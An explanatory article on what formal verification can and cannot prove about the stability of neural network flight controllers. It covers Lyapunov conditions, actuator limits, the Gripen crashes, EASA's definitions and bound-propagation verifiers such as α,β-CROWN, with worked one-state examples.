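# Can formal methods prove that a neural network flight controller stays stable under all inputs?

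## What it means to prove a neural network controller stable

A flight control law is the rule that turns pilot commands and sensor readings into commands to an aircraft's control surfaces or motors. Engineers have traditionally written these laws as explicit formulas, which a neural network controller replaces with a trained network. Formal methods, which use a computer to carry out or check a mathematical proof, can show that some of these controllers keep an aircraft stable, but only for a stated model of the aircraft, starting states in a bounded region, and disturbances below a stated size. No proof can cover every input, because control surfaces can deflect only so far.

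*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which software tools must certify the stability of a neural network that flies a quadrotor in two dimensions. The quadrotor is modeled by a second, small neural network trained to approximate its equations of motion. The stability claim covers only states where a function V is below a bound c, and each test instance covers a ring of these states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A successful proof holds for all of the infinitely many states in the ring, but it doesn't cover states outside the ring or show how far the learned model departs from a real quadrotor.

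### The closed loop and a small example

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Here the plant is the aircraft and its actuators, modeled by a set of equations. Its state is the list of numbers, such as pitch angle, pitch rate and airspeed, that determine its future behavior once the inputs are known. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) represents the state as a vector x with n components and the controller as a function π that maps x to a command u = π(x).

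Suppose the plant moves in discrete steps, so that a state x and a command u produce the next state x⁺ = f(x, u). Putting the controller's command into that equation gives

x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) = g(x),

which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call the closed-loop map. Each command changes the aircraft's motion, and the changed motion determines the next command. Stability is a property of g. Nobody can read it off the network π alone, however small the network is, because the same π may steady one aircraft and upset another.

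Neural network controllers often use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and applies ReLU to each result. Stacked layers compute a function that is linear on each of many regions of the input space, with kinks where the regions meet.

Two such neurons are enough for an example that can carry most of the ideas to come. Let x be a single number, for instance a scaled deviation in pitch from level flight, and let

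x⁺ = 1.1x + u, with u = −clip(0.6x, −1, 1).

Without control, x grows by a tenth at every step, as a small upset does in an unstable aircraft. The controller pushes back in proportion to x, but the clip holds the command between −1 and 1, as an actuator's limit would. The clip is a ReLU network with two neurons:

clip(0.6x, −1, 1) = −1 + ReLU(0.6x + 1) − ReLU(0.6x − 1).

When 0.6x is below −1, both neurons output zero and the sum is −1. When 0.6x is between −1 and 1, only the first neuron is active and the sum is 0.6x. When 0.6x is above 1, both neurons are active, their slopes cancel, and the sum is 1.

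When |x| is at most 5/3, the command stays within its limits and x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step. When x is above 5/3, the command is held at its limit and x⁺ = 1.1x − 1. Then 10 − x⁺ = 1.1(10 − x), so the distance from 10 grows by 10% at each step. A state between 5/3 and 10 therefore decreases until it is at or below 5/3, then halves at every step, while a state above 10 grows without bound. Negative states behave symmetrically. The closed loop therefore converges to zero only from states with |x| < 10, and it does so from all of them.

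### Equilibrium, attraction and invariance

An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays if nothing disturbs it, such as trimmed level flight. The example has equilibria at 0, 10 and −10. At x = 10, the controller's maximum correction exactly cancels the plant's growth (11 − 1 = 10), but even the slightest displacement grows, so an equilibrium need not be stable.

Control theorists usually want asymptotic stability. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, with the equilibrium placed at zero. First, for every distance ε > 0 there must be a distance δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it at all later times. Second, trajectories that start close enough must converge to the equilibrium.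 The first condition is needed because convergence alone would allow a control loop that swings far from the equilibrium after every tiny disturbance before it settles.

The set of starting states from which the loop converges is the region of attraction. If this region is the whole state space and the first part of the definition also holds, the stability is global; otherwise it is local. In the example, the region is the open interval from −10 to 10, so the stability is local, and a pilot needs to know those limits as much as the fact that the loop is stable.

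A forward invariant set is a set of states that trajectories never leave once inside. Such a set can be all a certifier needs to prove safety. Song and colleagues argue that if it contains no unsafe state, no trajectory that starts in it can reach one. They consider the case in which a vendor gives a regulator a finished controller that nobody may retrain to make the proof easier. In the example, one step takes the interval [−5, 5] into [−4.5, 4.5], which lies inside it, so a state that starts in [−5, 5] never reaches 6. But invariance does not imply convergence. The closed interval [−10, 10] is also forward invariant, yet a state that starts at either end point stays there.

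### Lyapunov's theorem

Simulation can miss instability, as the example shows. A run that starts at 9.9 will converge and one that starts at 10.1 will diverge, but after 20 steps they are at about 9.33 and 10.67, each still close to where it began. In the first run, the controller takes 47 steps to come off its limit. Longer runs would separate these two cases, but each run covers only one starting state, and there are infinitely many others between any two.

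In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without following individual trajectories. One looks for a function V of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Song and colleagues describe such a function as a pseudo potential energy. It is like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the marble always loses height, it must end at the bottom, whatever path it takes.

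For a discrete-time loop x⁺ = g(x) with its equilibrium at zero, and with g and V continuous, the conditions on a region around zero are

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and V(g(x)) < V(x) for x ≠ 0.

If these conditions hold, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is also bounded and lies inside the region, that set is forward invariant and every trajectory starting in it converges to zero.

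The proof starts from the fact that V decreases along a trajectory and cannot go below zero, so its values approach some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set of states where L ≤ V(x) ≤ c. This set is closed and bounded, so the drop V(x) − V(g(x)) has a smallest value m > 0 on it. After more than c/m steps, V would be negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and the state converges to the only point where V is zero.

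In continuous time the plant obeys a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), and the rate of change of V replaces the drop from one step to the next:

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, which points in the direction in which V increases fastest. The inequality means that V always decreases as the system moves. The other conditions are unchanged.

Either way, a claim about all trajectories over unlimited time becomes one inequality about single states, which can be checked without solving the equations of motion or choosing a simulation length. The inequality must still hold at infinitely many states in the region. Algebra and interval arithmetic can handle whole sets of states at once, which simulation cannot do.

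V(x) = x² works for the example. Where |x| ≤ 5/3, the next state is 0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its value. Where x is between 5/3 and 10, the next state 1.1x − 1 is positive and smaller than x, so V falls again. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x. This proves convergence from every starting state between −10 and 10, including those never simulated.

The set V(x) ≤ c must fit inside the checked region because V can decrease even as the state leaves that region, and nothing has been proved outside it. A discrete-time loop can also leave the region in a single step. Detailleur and colleagues prevent this by requiring the domain of V to be forward invariant. They also require V to decrease by at least some positive function of the distance from equilibrium, which keeps the theorem valid for loops that are not continuous.

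*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies the continuous-time version to a system with three states. The solver dReal, which decides formulas over the real numbers, confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a bounded set. A separate numerical calculation found that the set where V̇ is negative is larger than any set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits within the proven bounds. The paper takes this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the proof, because V can fall at a state from which the loop does not converge.

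So the verified region, where someone has completed a proof, can be smaller than the region of attraction, which is a property of the closed loop. If the algebra above had stopped at |x| ≤ 5, the verified region would end at 5, but the region of attraction would still reach 10. A failed search for V is also ambiguous, because the loop may be unstable or the search may have tried the wrong functions.

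### Two meanings of "stable"

Machine-learning assurance uses the same word for something else. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines "stability of the model" in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning as "keeping input-output relations of the model under small perturbations", and adds a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

In this formula, f is the trained model, not the plant. If two inputs differ by less than δ, the model's outputs must differ by less than ε. The paper also discusses the stability of a learning algorithm, meaning that small changes to the training data produce a similar model. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and has since released a Proposed Issue 03 for comment (EASA, 2026), which covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), among other additions.

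EASA's definition uses the same Greek letters as the control theorist's, so the two are easy to confuse. The control definition covers the closed loop's behavior over all future time, while EASA's covers a single evaluation of the network and does not refer to an aircraft.

A network can pass EASA's test and still fail to stabilise the plant. With the same plant, x⁺ = 1.1x + u, the controller u = −0.05x is so insensitive that a sensor error of 0.1 changes the command by only 0.005. But the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.05x, which diverges from every starting state except zero.

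A stable loop can also fail EASA's test. For example, with no limit on u, the controller could be u = −0.6x when x is below 1 and u = −1.6x when x is 1 or more. The closed loop is then 0.5x below the threshold and −0.5x at or above it. The deviation halves at every step from any start, so the loop is globally asymptotically stable. But at x = 1, an arbitrarily small change in the reading makes the command jump from −0.6 to −1.6. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce the jump exactly, but it can approximate it with a steep ramp between 0.999 and 1. The deviation still shrinks by about half at each step, but a change of 0.001 in the reading can move the command by a full unit, so the network fails the test for δ = 0.002 and ε = 0.5.

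Every ReLU network is continuous and has bounded slopes, so for any ε, some δ is small enough to make the formula true. Verifying the property is therefore informative only once the applicant has fixed both numbers, presumably from the size of the sensor noise and the change of command that the aircraft can tolerate. EASA asks applicants to verify it across the whole operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component is designed to operate. A report that a tool has "verified the stability" of a flight control network may contain no evidence that the aircraft returns to level flight, even if the verification was thorough.

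### Normal and abnormal inputs

The phrase "all inputs" needs the same care, because things that an engineer would call inputs enter the equations at different places.

| Input | Where it enters | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured state | the argument x of the controller | a reading in the expected flight conditions | a reading far outside them |
| Pilot command | a target that moves the equilibrium | a permitted manoeuvre | a command beyond the permitted range |
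| Gust | an extra term d in x⁺ = f(x, u, d) | turbulence within the design level | a stronger gust |
| Sensor error | the controller receives x + e in place of x | small noise | a stuck, biased or missing signal |
| Actuator failure | the plant f itself changes | none | a jammed surface or a lost motor |
| Out-of-range data | the software receives a value it was not specified for | none | an impossible airspeed or a corrupted number |

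Lyapunov's theorem, as stated above, covers only the first row. Its inequality ranges over states and doesn't include gusts, sensor errors or changes in the plant. To cover those, a proof must include extra variables, each with its own bounds. Sometimes the conclusion must change too. Under a gust that never dies away, the state cannot settle at one point, so a proof can show at most that it stays near that point.

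Aviation software practice separates normal from abnormal differently. Under DO-178C, the standard that governs most certified airborne software, engineers check each requirement with normal-range tests, which use valid values, including those at the edges of the valid range, and robustness tests, which use invalid values and abnormal conditions. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, robustness testing must show that abnormal inputs or conditions cause no unwanted behaviour in software at Level C or the more critical Levels A and B. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade journal Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions that engineers examine. The right response to many of these is to reject the reading or raise an alarm, which is different from flying the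 aircraft back to equilibrium.

EASA sorts data for learned components into finer categories. Nominal data lie inside the operational design domain and away from its rare or awkward cases. An outlier lies outside the permitted range of at least one parameter. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or different conditions than the training data. They can be harder to catch, because each value may be within range even though the combination never appeared in the training data. EASA's "robustness" covers performance under "all foreseeable conditions", including adverse ones such as out-of-distribution inputs and inputs that an adversary has constructed.

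Neither scheme's boundary matches that of a stability proof. Suppose the sensor in the one-state example has a valid range from −15 to 15, and the state is 12. The reading is accurate and in range, so a normal-range test would include values like it. The network returns −1, as specified, so the test passes. But the state rises to 12.2, then 12.42, and the aircraft does not recover.

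## Why no flight controller can be stable under every input

A better-trained network would not have saved the aircraft that started at x = 12, because the plant's own growth there adds 1.2 to x per step and the actuator can subtract at most 1. For many aircraft, the claim "stable under all inputs" is false no matter which controller they use, so a proof has to specify the limits within which it holds.

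### Limited control authority

In the one-state example, x⁺ = 1.1x + u with |u| ≤ 1. Suppose x is above 10. Whatever the controller does, u is at least −1, so

x⁺ − 10 ≥ 1.1x − 1 − 10 = 1.1(x − 10).

The distance from 10 grows by at least 10% at every step. This argument depends only on the controller's limit, so x would still diverge if the controller were a network of any size, stored the whole flight history or even had information about the future. By symmetry, the same holds below −10, and no command can bring x back from exactly 10 or −10.

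The two-neuron network recovers every state between −10 and 10, so this open interval is the maximal recoverable set, the set of states from which at least one controller could return the plant to equilibrium. No controller's region of attraction can extend beyond it. The set depends only on the plant and its actuator, so training cannot change it. On a different aircraft, an actuator limit of 2 would put the boundary at ±20, and a plant whose state grows by 20% a step would put it at ±5.

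The argument carries over to linear plants with many states. Write the plant as ẋ = Ax + Bu, and suppose the matrix A has a positive eigenvalue λ, which means that some combination of the states grows exponentially when nobody controls it. Let w be the matching left eigenvector, so that wᵀA = λwᵀ, and follow the single number z = wᵀx:

ż = λz + wᵀBu.

If the actuator limits keep |wᵀBu| below some bound b, any z above b/λ keeps growing, whatever u is. Gunter Stein (2003) used this argument in his lecture *Respect the Unstable* to show that bounded controls can stabilize an unstable linear system only locally. The argument also works for a complex eigenvalue with a positive real part, if z is complex and we track its magnitude.

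*A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls* (Sussmann, Sontag and Yang, 1994) proved the converse. If no eigenvalue has a positive real part, and the controls can influence every part of the system that doesn't die out by itself, then some bounded controller stabilizes the plant from every starting state. One of the paper's two constructions is a network with a single hidden layer. *Global Stabilization of Linear Discrete-Time-Systems with Bounded Feedback* (Yang et al., 1997) proved the analogous result for discrete time, where no eigenvalue may have a magnitude above 1, a condition the example fails because its eigenvalue is 1.1.

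### Airplanes that are unstable by design

An airplane is unstable in pitch when its lift acts, in effect, at a point ahead of its center of gravity. If the nose rises a little, lift increases and pushes the nose up further. Designers accept this because, as Stein explains, the tail of a stable airplane has to push down to balance the wing, which works against the lift, and the tail itself adds weight. A less stable airplane needs less downward force and a lighter tail, and it can respond faster to commands.

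NASA's X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an unstable eigenvalue as large as 6 per second in some flight conditions. At that rate, a deviation doubles in about 0.12 seconds. Sweden's Gripen fighter is unstable at subsonic speeds. According to a parliamentary commission's report, printed in FV-nytt's *Positivt innehåll* (1994), an uncorrected pitching moment can make the aircraft uncontrollable within about a second. The commission listed the F-16, the F-117 and the French Rafale among other unstable combat aircraft.

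An unstable aircraft also tolerates less delay, even well inside the recoverable set. Engineers measure this tolerance as phase margin, the extra lag that a loop can take before it goes unstable. For linear loops, a theorem by Hendrik Bode limits how well any controller can do, given the plant's instability and the range of frequencies over which the hardware responds predictably. On the X-29, that range ended at about 40 radians per second. Stein's best loop within those constraints had a phase margin of 35°, below the military requirement of 45°. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the requirement, and the aircraft flew under a waiver. The same limit applies to a smooth neural network near trim, because it behaves almost linearly for small deviations.

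### Rate limits and the Gripen crashes

Actuators also have a maximum speed, which can matter more than how far they deflect. Suppose the actuator in the example can change u by at most 0.2 per step, and x starts at 9 with u at zero. Even if the controller commands −0.2, then −0.4, and so on, x rises to 9.7 and then to 10.27, which is too far to recover. The largest recoverable x is now about 8.3 if the surface starts centered, and about 3.5 if it starts fully deflected the wrong way, because the actuator then needs ten steps to reach the opposite stop. A proof for such a loop must therefore include the actuator's position in the state.

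Stein found the same abruptness when he simulated an X-29 controller with rate limits. Small commands gave ordinary responses, but once the control surfaces reached their maximum rate, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge.

A pilot can make this worse while acting reasonably. When a rate-limited surface has fallen behind its command, it keeps moving in its original direction for a while after the pilot reverses the stick. The pilot sees no response and pushes harder, which puts the surface further behind. Soon the corrections arrive so late that they amplify the motion instead of damping it. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), the record of a meeting held by NATO's aerospace research advisory group, notes that all the catastrophic cases reviewed there involved actuator rate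 limiting. The review's presenters regarded such oscillations as failures of the design process, not the pilot.

Two of those cases involved Gripens. The first crashed on landing in February 1989, after turbulence set off a rolling motion and the control surfaces reached their rate limits. The second crashed during a display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. According to Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official accident report, the pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h. He briefly applied full right stick to level the wings while also pushing the stick forward. After about 20° of roll he reversed the roll command, but the aircraft rolled some 20° past level. The nose then rose unexpectedly, he pushed forward, and the aircraft began to swing in roll and pitch. After two swings it pitched up into a stall, and he ejected. The aircraft came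 down still stalled, with the engine running. The wind was light, and the pilot had flown about 50 earlier displays in the type.

Saab's engineers explained the mechanism at the AGARD workshop. The first roll command drove the control surfaces to their deflection limit and soon after to their rate limit, and the reversal drove them further into rate limiting. The Gripen uses the same surfaces to maneuver and to stabilize itself, so while the pilot's commands took up all the available movement, the stabilizing loops had no effect. The delay between a pitch command and the aircraft's response rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Statens haverikommission attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

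Saab's assessments had shown that full stick in roll and pitch together could saturate the control surfaces and make the aircraft depart from controlled flight. The company planned a fix for production aircraft but kept flying in the meantime because the test program had only a few aircraft and it expected controlled conditions to keep them safe. In effect, Saab assumed a limit on the pilot's inputs that no onboard system enforced.

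The crash doesn't show that the aircraft was beyond recovery when the pilot began to level the wings, because a different control law might have kept it under control. Saab did change the law, and FlightGlobal reported that the new software had filters that limit stick movements as the control surfaces near their maximum rates. Saab's engineers told the workshop that their revised control strategy weakened the response to a sudden command, which tended to make the aircraft less agile.

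### Gusts stronger than the controls

A gust adds a term d to the example, so that x⁺ = 1.1x + u + d. If the gust can reach size D and always pushes away from zero, the controller has only 1 − D of its input left to push x back. The recoverable set shrinks to |x| < 10(1 − D), which is |x| < 5 for D = 0.5 and empty for D = 1.

With D = 1.5, the gust can drive the state away from any starting point, including the equilibrium itself. Start at x = 0 and let the controller push back with its full strength from the first step. After k steps,

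x ≥ 5(1.1ᵏ − 1),

which passes 10 at the twelfth step. From then on no controller can recover, even if the air turns calm. From any other starting state, a gust that pushes the way the aircraft has already moved gets there sooner.

A gust's duration matters as well as its strength. If the same gust stops after five steps, x rises only to about 4.65, and the two-neuron network then brings the state back to zero. A proof can therefore cover gusts stronger than the controls if it also limits how long they last. Stein similarly wrote that engineers must verify that the worst outside disturbances cannot push the closed loop out of its region of attraction.

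### A dead sensor

If the only sensor sticks at zero, the network receives 0 and returns u = 0, so x grows by 10% a step. A deviation of 0.1, perhaps too small for anyone to notice, passes 10 after 49 steps.

No cleverer controller would help. Take two starting states, x and y. The stuck sensor sends the same readings in both cases, so the controller issues the same commands, even if it has a memory. Those commands cancel when one subtracts one trajectory from the other, which leaves

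x⁺ − y⁺ = 1.1(x − y).

The two trajectories move apart forever, so at most one can converge to zero. Any given sequence of commands can therefore bring the aircraft's state to zero from at most one starting state. A jammed actuator has the same effect because it also holds the command fixed regardless of what the aircraft does.

The usual defense against faults is redundancy. According to Stein, a system that decides by majority vote needs 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures. The X-29 had three digital channels and three analog backups in case the digital channels all shared a design error. But any finite number of channels can fail together, so a claim about faults has to state which faults it covers.

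### Aircraft that are stable without control

Most of this depends on the plant being unstable, and many aircraft aren't. Stein notes that the Airbus A320, though flown entirely through computers, is not statically unstable. If the example becomes x⁺ = 0.9x + u, all three difficulties ease. The same two-neuron network then stabilizes the loop from every starting state. If the sensor sticks at zero, x decays to zero without control. A lasting gust of 1.5 pushes x toward 5, where it stays.

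A naturally stable aircraft escapes the limit on control authority, but only within the linear model. That model describes small deviations from one flight condition, and a gust that pushes the aircraft far from that condition may already have stalled the wing. Stability can also change with speed. The Gripen becomes stable at supersonic speeds because its center of lift moves back behind its center of gravity. Natural stability returns an aircraft to trim, but that isn't always enough to keep it safe. Stein points out that an A320 that lost its flight controls could go on cruising, but that a complete loss just before an automatic touchdown could be catastrophic.

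A controller can also destabilize a stable plant. With x⁺ = 0.9x + u, the high-gain law u = −clip(2x, −1, 1) turns x into −1.1x near zero. The deviation changes sign and grows at each step until the actuator saturates, and the state then oscillates between about −0.53 and 0.53 indefinitely. So even a stable plant needs a stability proof for the particular network controlling it, and that proof too may cover only a bounded region. Wahby, Schenk and Ducard (2026), in *SOS-based Stability Verification for Saturated INDI Control of Hybrid-VTOL Aircraft*, studied a small aircraft whose pitch rate dies away without control. Their certificate covers a bounded set of states, including some where the control surfaces are saturated, for a linearized model at 20 m/s.

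### The form of a provable claim

Once the controller is fixed, a claim that can be proved has roughly this form:

for all starting states x₀ in X, all disturbances d₀, d₁, d₂, … in D, and all faults in a list F, the state stays in S at all times and ends up in T.

S contains only safe states, and T is a small set around the equilibrium. D should include the pilot's commands as well as gusts, in any order and with any timing. A proof that assumes the stick stays centered doesn't cover pilot-induced oscillation. If the proof covers only moderate stick movements, the aircraft needs something on board to keep them moderate.

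The original example, x⁺ = 1.1x + u + d, satisfies a claim of this kind if the aircraft has three sensors and the two-neuron network uses the middle reading. Then for every start with |x| ≤ 4, every sequence of gusts with |d| ≤ 0.5, and any failure of at most one sensor, |x| never exceeds 4, and it eventually falls below 1.01 and stays there.

With two good sensors, at least two readings equal x, so the middle reading equals x whatever the third one is. When x is between 5/3 and 4, the command is −1 and x⁺ is at most 1.1x − 0.5. So x falls by at least 0.1 per step and reaches 5/3 or below within 24 steps, without passing zero on the way. When |x| is at most 5/3, |x⁺| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.5. Any excess of |x| over 1 therefore at least halves at every step, and a state with |x| ≤ 1 stays there. By symmetry, the same proof covers negative states.

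The aircraft may not stay stable under a longer list of faults. If two sensors stick at zero, the middle reading is also zero, and the aircraft's deviation again grows by 10% a step.

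## Checking a Lyapunov function over every state in a region

The earlier examples needed only a few lines of algebra because the controller has two neurons and the state is one number. With hundreds of neurons and six state variables, there are too many cases to work through by hand, so a program has to check the Lyapunov conditions. The program takes the controller π and a candidate function V, which is often another neural network trained for the purpose, and must decide whether V decreases at every state in a region.

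### The condition over a box

Verifiers work most easily on boxes, where each state variable has its own lower and upper limit, such as a pitch angle between −10° and 10° and a pitch rate between −20 and 20 degrees per second. But a Lyapunov proof establishes stability on a sublevel set, which contains all states where V is below some number ρ and usually has a curved boundary. Requiring V to decrease over the whole box is often too strict, because the corners may contain states from which the aircraft doesn't recover, and one such state makes the check fail.

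Li and colleagues therefore exempt the states where V is large. For a discrete-time loop x⁺ = g(x) and a box B, they require every state x in B to satisfy at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets a minimum rate of decrease. As before, V is continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Let S be the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ. The proof that S lies inside the region of attraction takes three lines:

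1. If x is in S, then V(x) < ρ, so g(x) must lie in B with V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, which puts g(x) in S too.
2. Repeating this step gives V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏV(x₀) after k steps, which tends to zero.
3. B is closed and bounded, and V is zero only at the equilibrium, so the state converges to it.

The box may cut off part of the sublevel set without spoiling the argument, because the condition itself keeps the next state inside B.

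In the one-state example, take B = [−12, 12], V(x) = |x|, ρ = 9 and κ = 0.01. States with |x| > 10 diverge, but they pass the check because V is at least 9 there. When |x| < 9, the next value of |x| is at most 0.99 times the current one, so the proof covers every start in that range. Raising ρ toward the true limit of 10 requires a smaller κ, because a state x above 5/3 shrinks only by the fraction 1/x − 0.1 in one step. At ρ = 9.9, κ can be no more than about 0.001, and at ρ = 10 no positive κ works.

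### Continuous time and the hole around the equilibrium

In continuous time, Li and colleagues use two levels, c₁ < c₂, and check two conditions over the box:

- wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, V̇(x) ≤ −κV(x)
- wherever x is on a face of the box and V(x) ≤ c₂, the velocity f(x, π(x)) does not point out of the box

The second condition is necessary because a continuous trajectory could otherwise leave the box through a face while V was still falling. Together, the two conditions guarantee that every trajectory starting in the box with V(x) ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller set V(x) ≤ c₁ and stays there. Since V falls at least as fast as e^(−κt), this takes at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. With c₂ = 100c₁ and κ = 0.1 per second, the bound is about 46 seconds.

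The check of whether V decreases leaves out the states with V(x) < c₁, a small region around the equilibrium. It leaves them out because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium and so close to zero nearby that any slack in a computed bound is larger than the margin to be proved. Discrete-time checks have the same problem. Li and colleagues set κ = 0.1 in one of their code samples and let the inequality fail by up to 10⁻⁶, which guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵.

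As a result, the check no longer proves asymptotic stability. It shows that the aircraft comes close to trim and stays close, but inside the hole the aircraft could oscillate forever, as the high-gain controller x⁺ = 0.9x − clip(2x, −1, 1) does between −0.53 and 0.53. Whether that matters depends on the size of the hole, which varies widely. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) excludes a radius of 10⁻⁶ with its own tool. It gives radii of about 10⁻⁴ for the tool FOSSIL, 10⁻² for the tool LyZNet, and 0.1, after rescaling, for a method that Li and three co-authors published in 2025. If the state is an angle in radians, a radius of 10⁻² is about half a degree.

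Engineers can cover the hole around the equilibrium with a separate proof. Near the equilibrium, a smooth closed loop is almost linear, and a stable linear loop always has a quadratic Lyapunov function. If engineers prove that this function satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on a neighborhood containing the hole, the two proofs together establish convergence. LyZNet combines a quadratic Lyapunov function with a neural one.

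### Linear bound propagation

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, turns such a condition into the form F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. It then looks for a linear function, plus a constant, that lies below F everywhere in the box:

F(x) ≥ a·x + b.

The right-hand side is lowest where each state variable with a positive coefficient in a is at the lower limit of the box and each one with a negative coefficient is at the upper limit. If this lowest value is above zero, F is positive at every state in the box.

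Take F(x) = x − x⁺ on the interval [1, 9] in the one-state example. The next state is positive there, so F is the amount by which V(x) = |x| falls in one step. Writing the controller out as its two neurons gives

F(x) = −0.1x − 1 + h₁ − h₂,

where h₁ = ReLU(0.6x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(0.6x − 1). The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 9.

Plain interval arithmetic computes the range of each term separately. On [1, 9], −0.1x is at least −0.9, h₁ is at least 1.6, and h₂ is at most 4.4, so

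F(x) ≥ −0.9 − 1 + 1.6 − 4.4 = −4.7.

This bound is true but useless because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = 9, and x cannot equal both at once.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping each neuron's dependence on x. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(z) and z is known to lie between ℓ and u. If ℓ ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and h = z exactly. If u ≤ 0, then h = 0. Otherwise the neuron can switch, and two straight lines enclose it:

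αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1, and α,β-CROWN can adjust the slopes to improve the final bound.

In the example, h₁ is always active, so it equals 0.6x + 1. The input to h₂ ranges from −0.4 to 4.4, so its upper line is

h₂ ≤ (4.4/4.8)(0.6x − 1 + 0.4) = 0.55x − 0.55.

The calculation runs backward from the output. F contains h₂ with a minus sign, so a lower bound on F needs the upper bound on h₂. Substituting both neurons gives

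F(x) ≥ −0.1x − 1 + (0.6x + 1) − (0.55x − 0.55) = −0.05x + 0.55.

Over the interval, the right-hand side is smallest at x = 9, where it is 0.10, so one pass proves that x decreases at every state between 1 and 9.

For a deeper network, the program repeats this substitution at each layer, starting from the output. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative, then rewrites the neuron's input in terms of the layer before, until only x is left. To get the ranges ℓ and u for hidden neurons, it runs the same procedure with each of those neurons as the output. According to Li and colleagues, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, the basic operation in training a network.

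### Products and splitting

A Lyapunov check also has to bound operations other than ReLU. Tangent lines and chords can enclose the sines and cosines in the equations of motion. Products appear whenever V is quadratic, and in continuous time V̇ is a sum of products, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)). To handle the gradient, α,β-CROWN adds the steps of the chain rule to the calculation and bounds them like any other operations.

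For a product pq with p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, the bound follows from the fact that (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative:

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

Using the upper limits of p and q in the same way gives a second lower bound, and combining the upper limit of one with the lower limit of the other gives two upper bounds. These four are called McCormick bounds. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound.

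They can be very loose on a wide interval. Suppose we use V(x) = x² in the example, so that the drop in one step is x² − (x⁺)², and apply McCormick bounds to each square. On [1, 9] the true drop is never less than 0.75, but the best lower bound is about −31. The verifier then splits the interval and tries again on each piece, a method called branch and bound:

| Pieces | Best lower bound on each piece |
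|---|---|
| [1, 9] | −30.7 |
| [1, 5], [5, 9] | −5.3, −4.7 |
| [1, 3], [3, 5], [5, 7], [7, 9] | 0.23, 2.23, 2.43, 0.95 |

With four pieces, every bound is positive, which completes the proof. Halving the width of an interval cuts the error of a McCormick bound to a quarter. Splitting also leaves some neurons in a single state throughout a piece. For example, h₂ switches at x = 5/3, so it is always active on three of the four pieces.

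Rewriting the formula can help as much as splitting the interval. The same drop equals (x − x⁺)(x + x⁺), and a McCormick relaxation of that product gives a lower bound of 0.75 over all of [1, 9] without any splitting.

With several state variables, the verifier must also choose which one to split. It can halve the longest edge of the box, or the edge that contributes most to the variation of the linear bound, which is the edge i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ). A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes rises quickly with the number of variables. Cutting each edge into four pieces gives four boxes for one variable and 4,096 for six. α,β-CROWN can also split on a neuron, treating its active and inactive cases separately.

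A bound that fails on a whole box may still prove the condition on part of it. On [1, 11], linear bound propagation gives F(x) ≥ −0.06x + 0.56, which is positive up to x = 9.33, so only the rest of the interval needs more work. The α,β-CROWN team built this idea into a method called Clip-and-Verify. According to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the method cuts the size and running time of checks on neural Lyapunov functions by over 50%.

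### Verified, falsified and unknown

α,β-CROWN first tries to disprove the condition. It starts from many states in the box and follows the gradient of F downhill, looking for a state where the condition fails. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box, then begins to split. The run ends with one of three answers.

"Verified" means the bounds prove the condition on every piece. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when the condition is false. Linear bounds are sound in exact arithmetic, though rounding errors and programming mistakes can produce a false proof.

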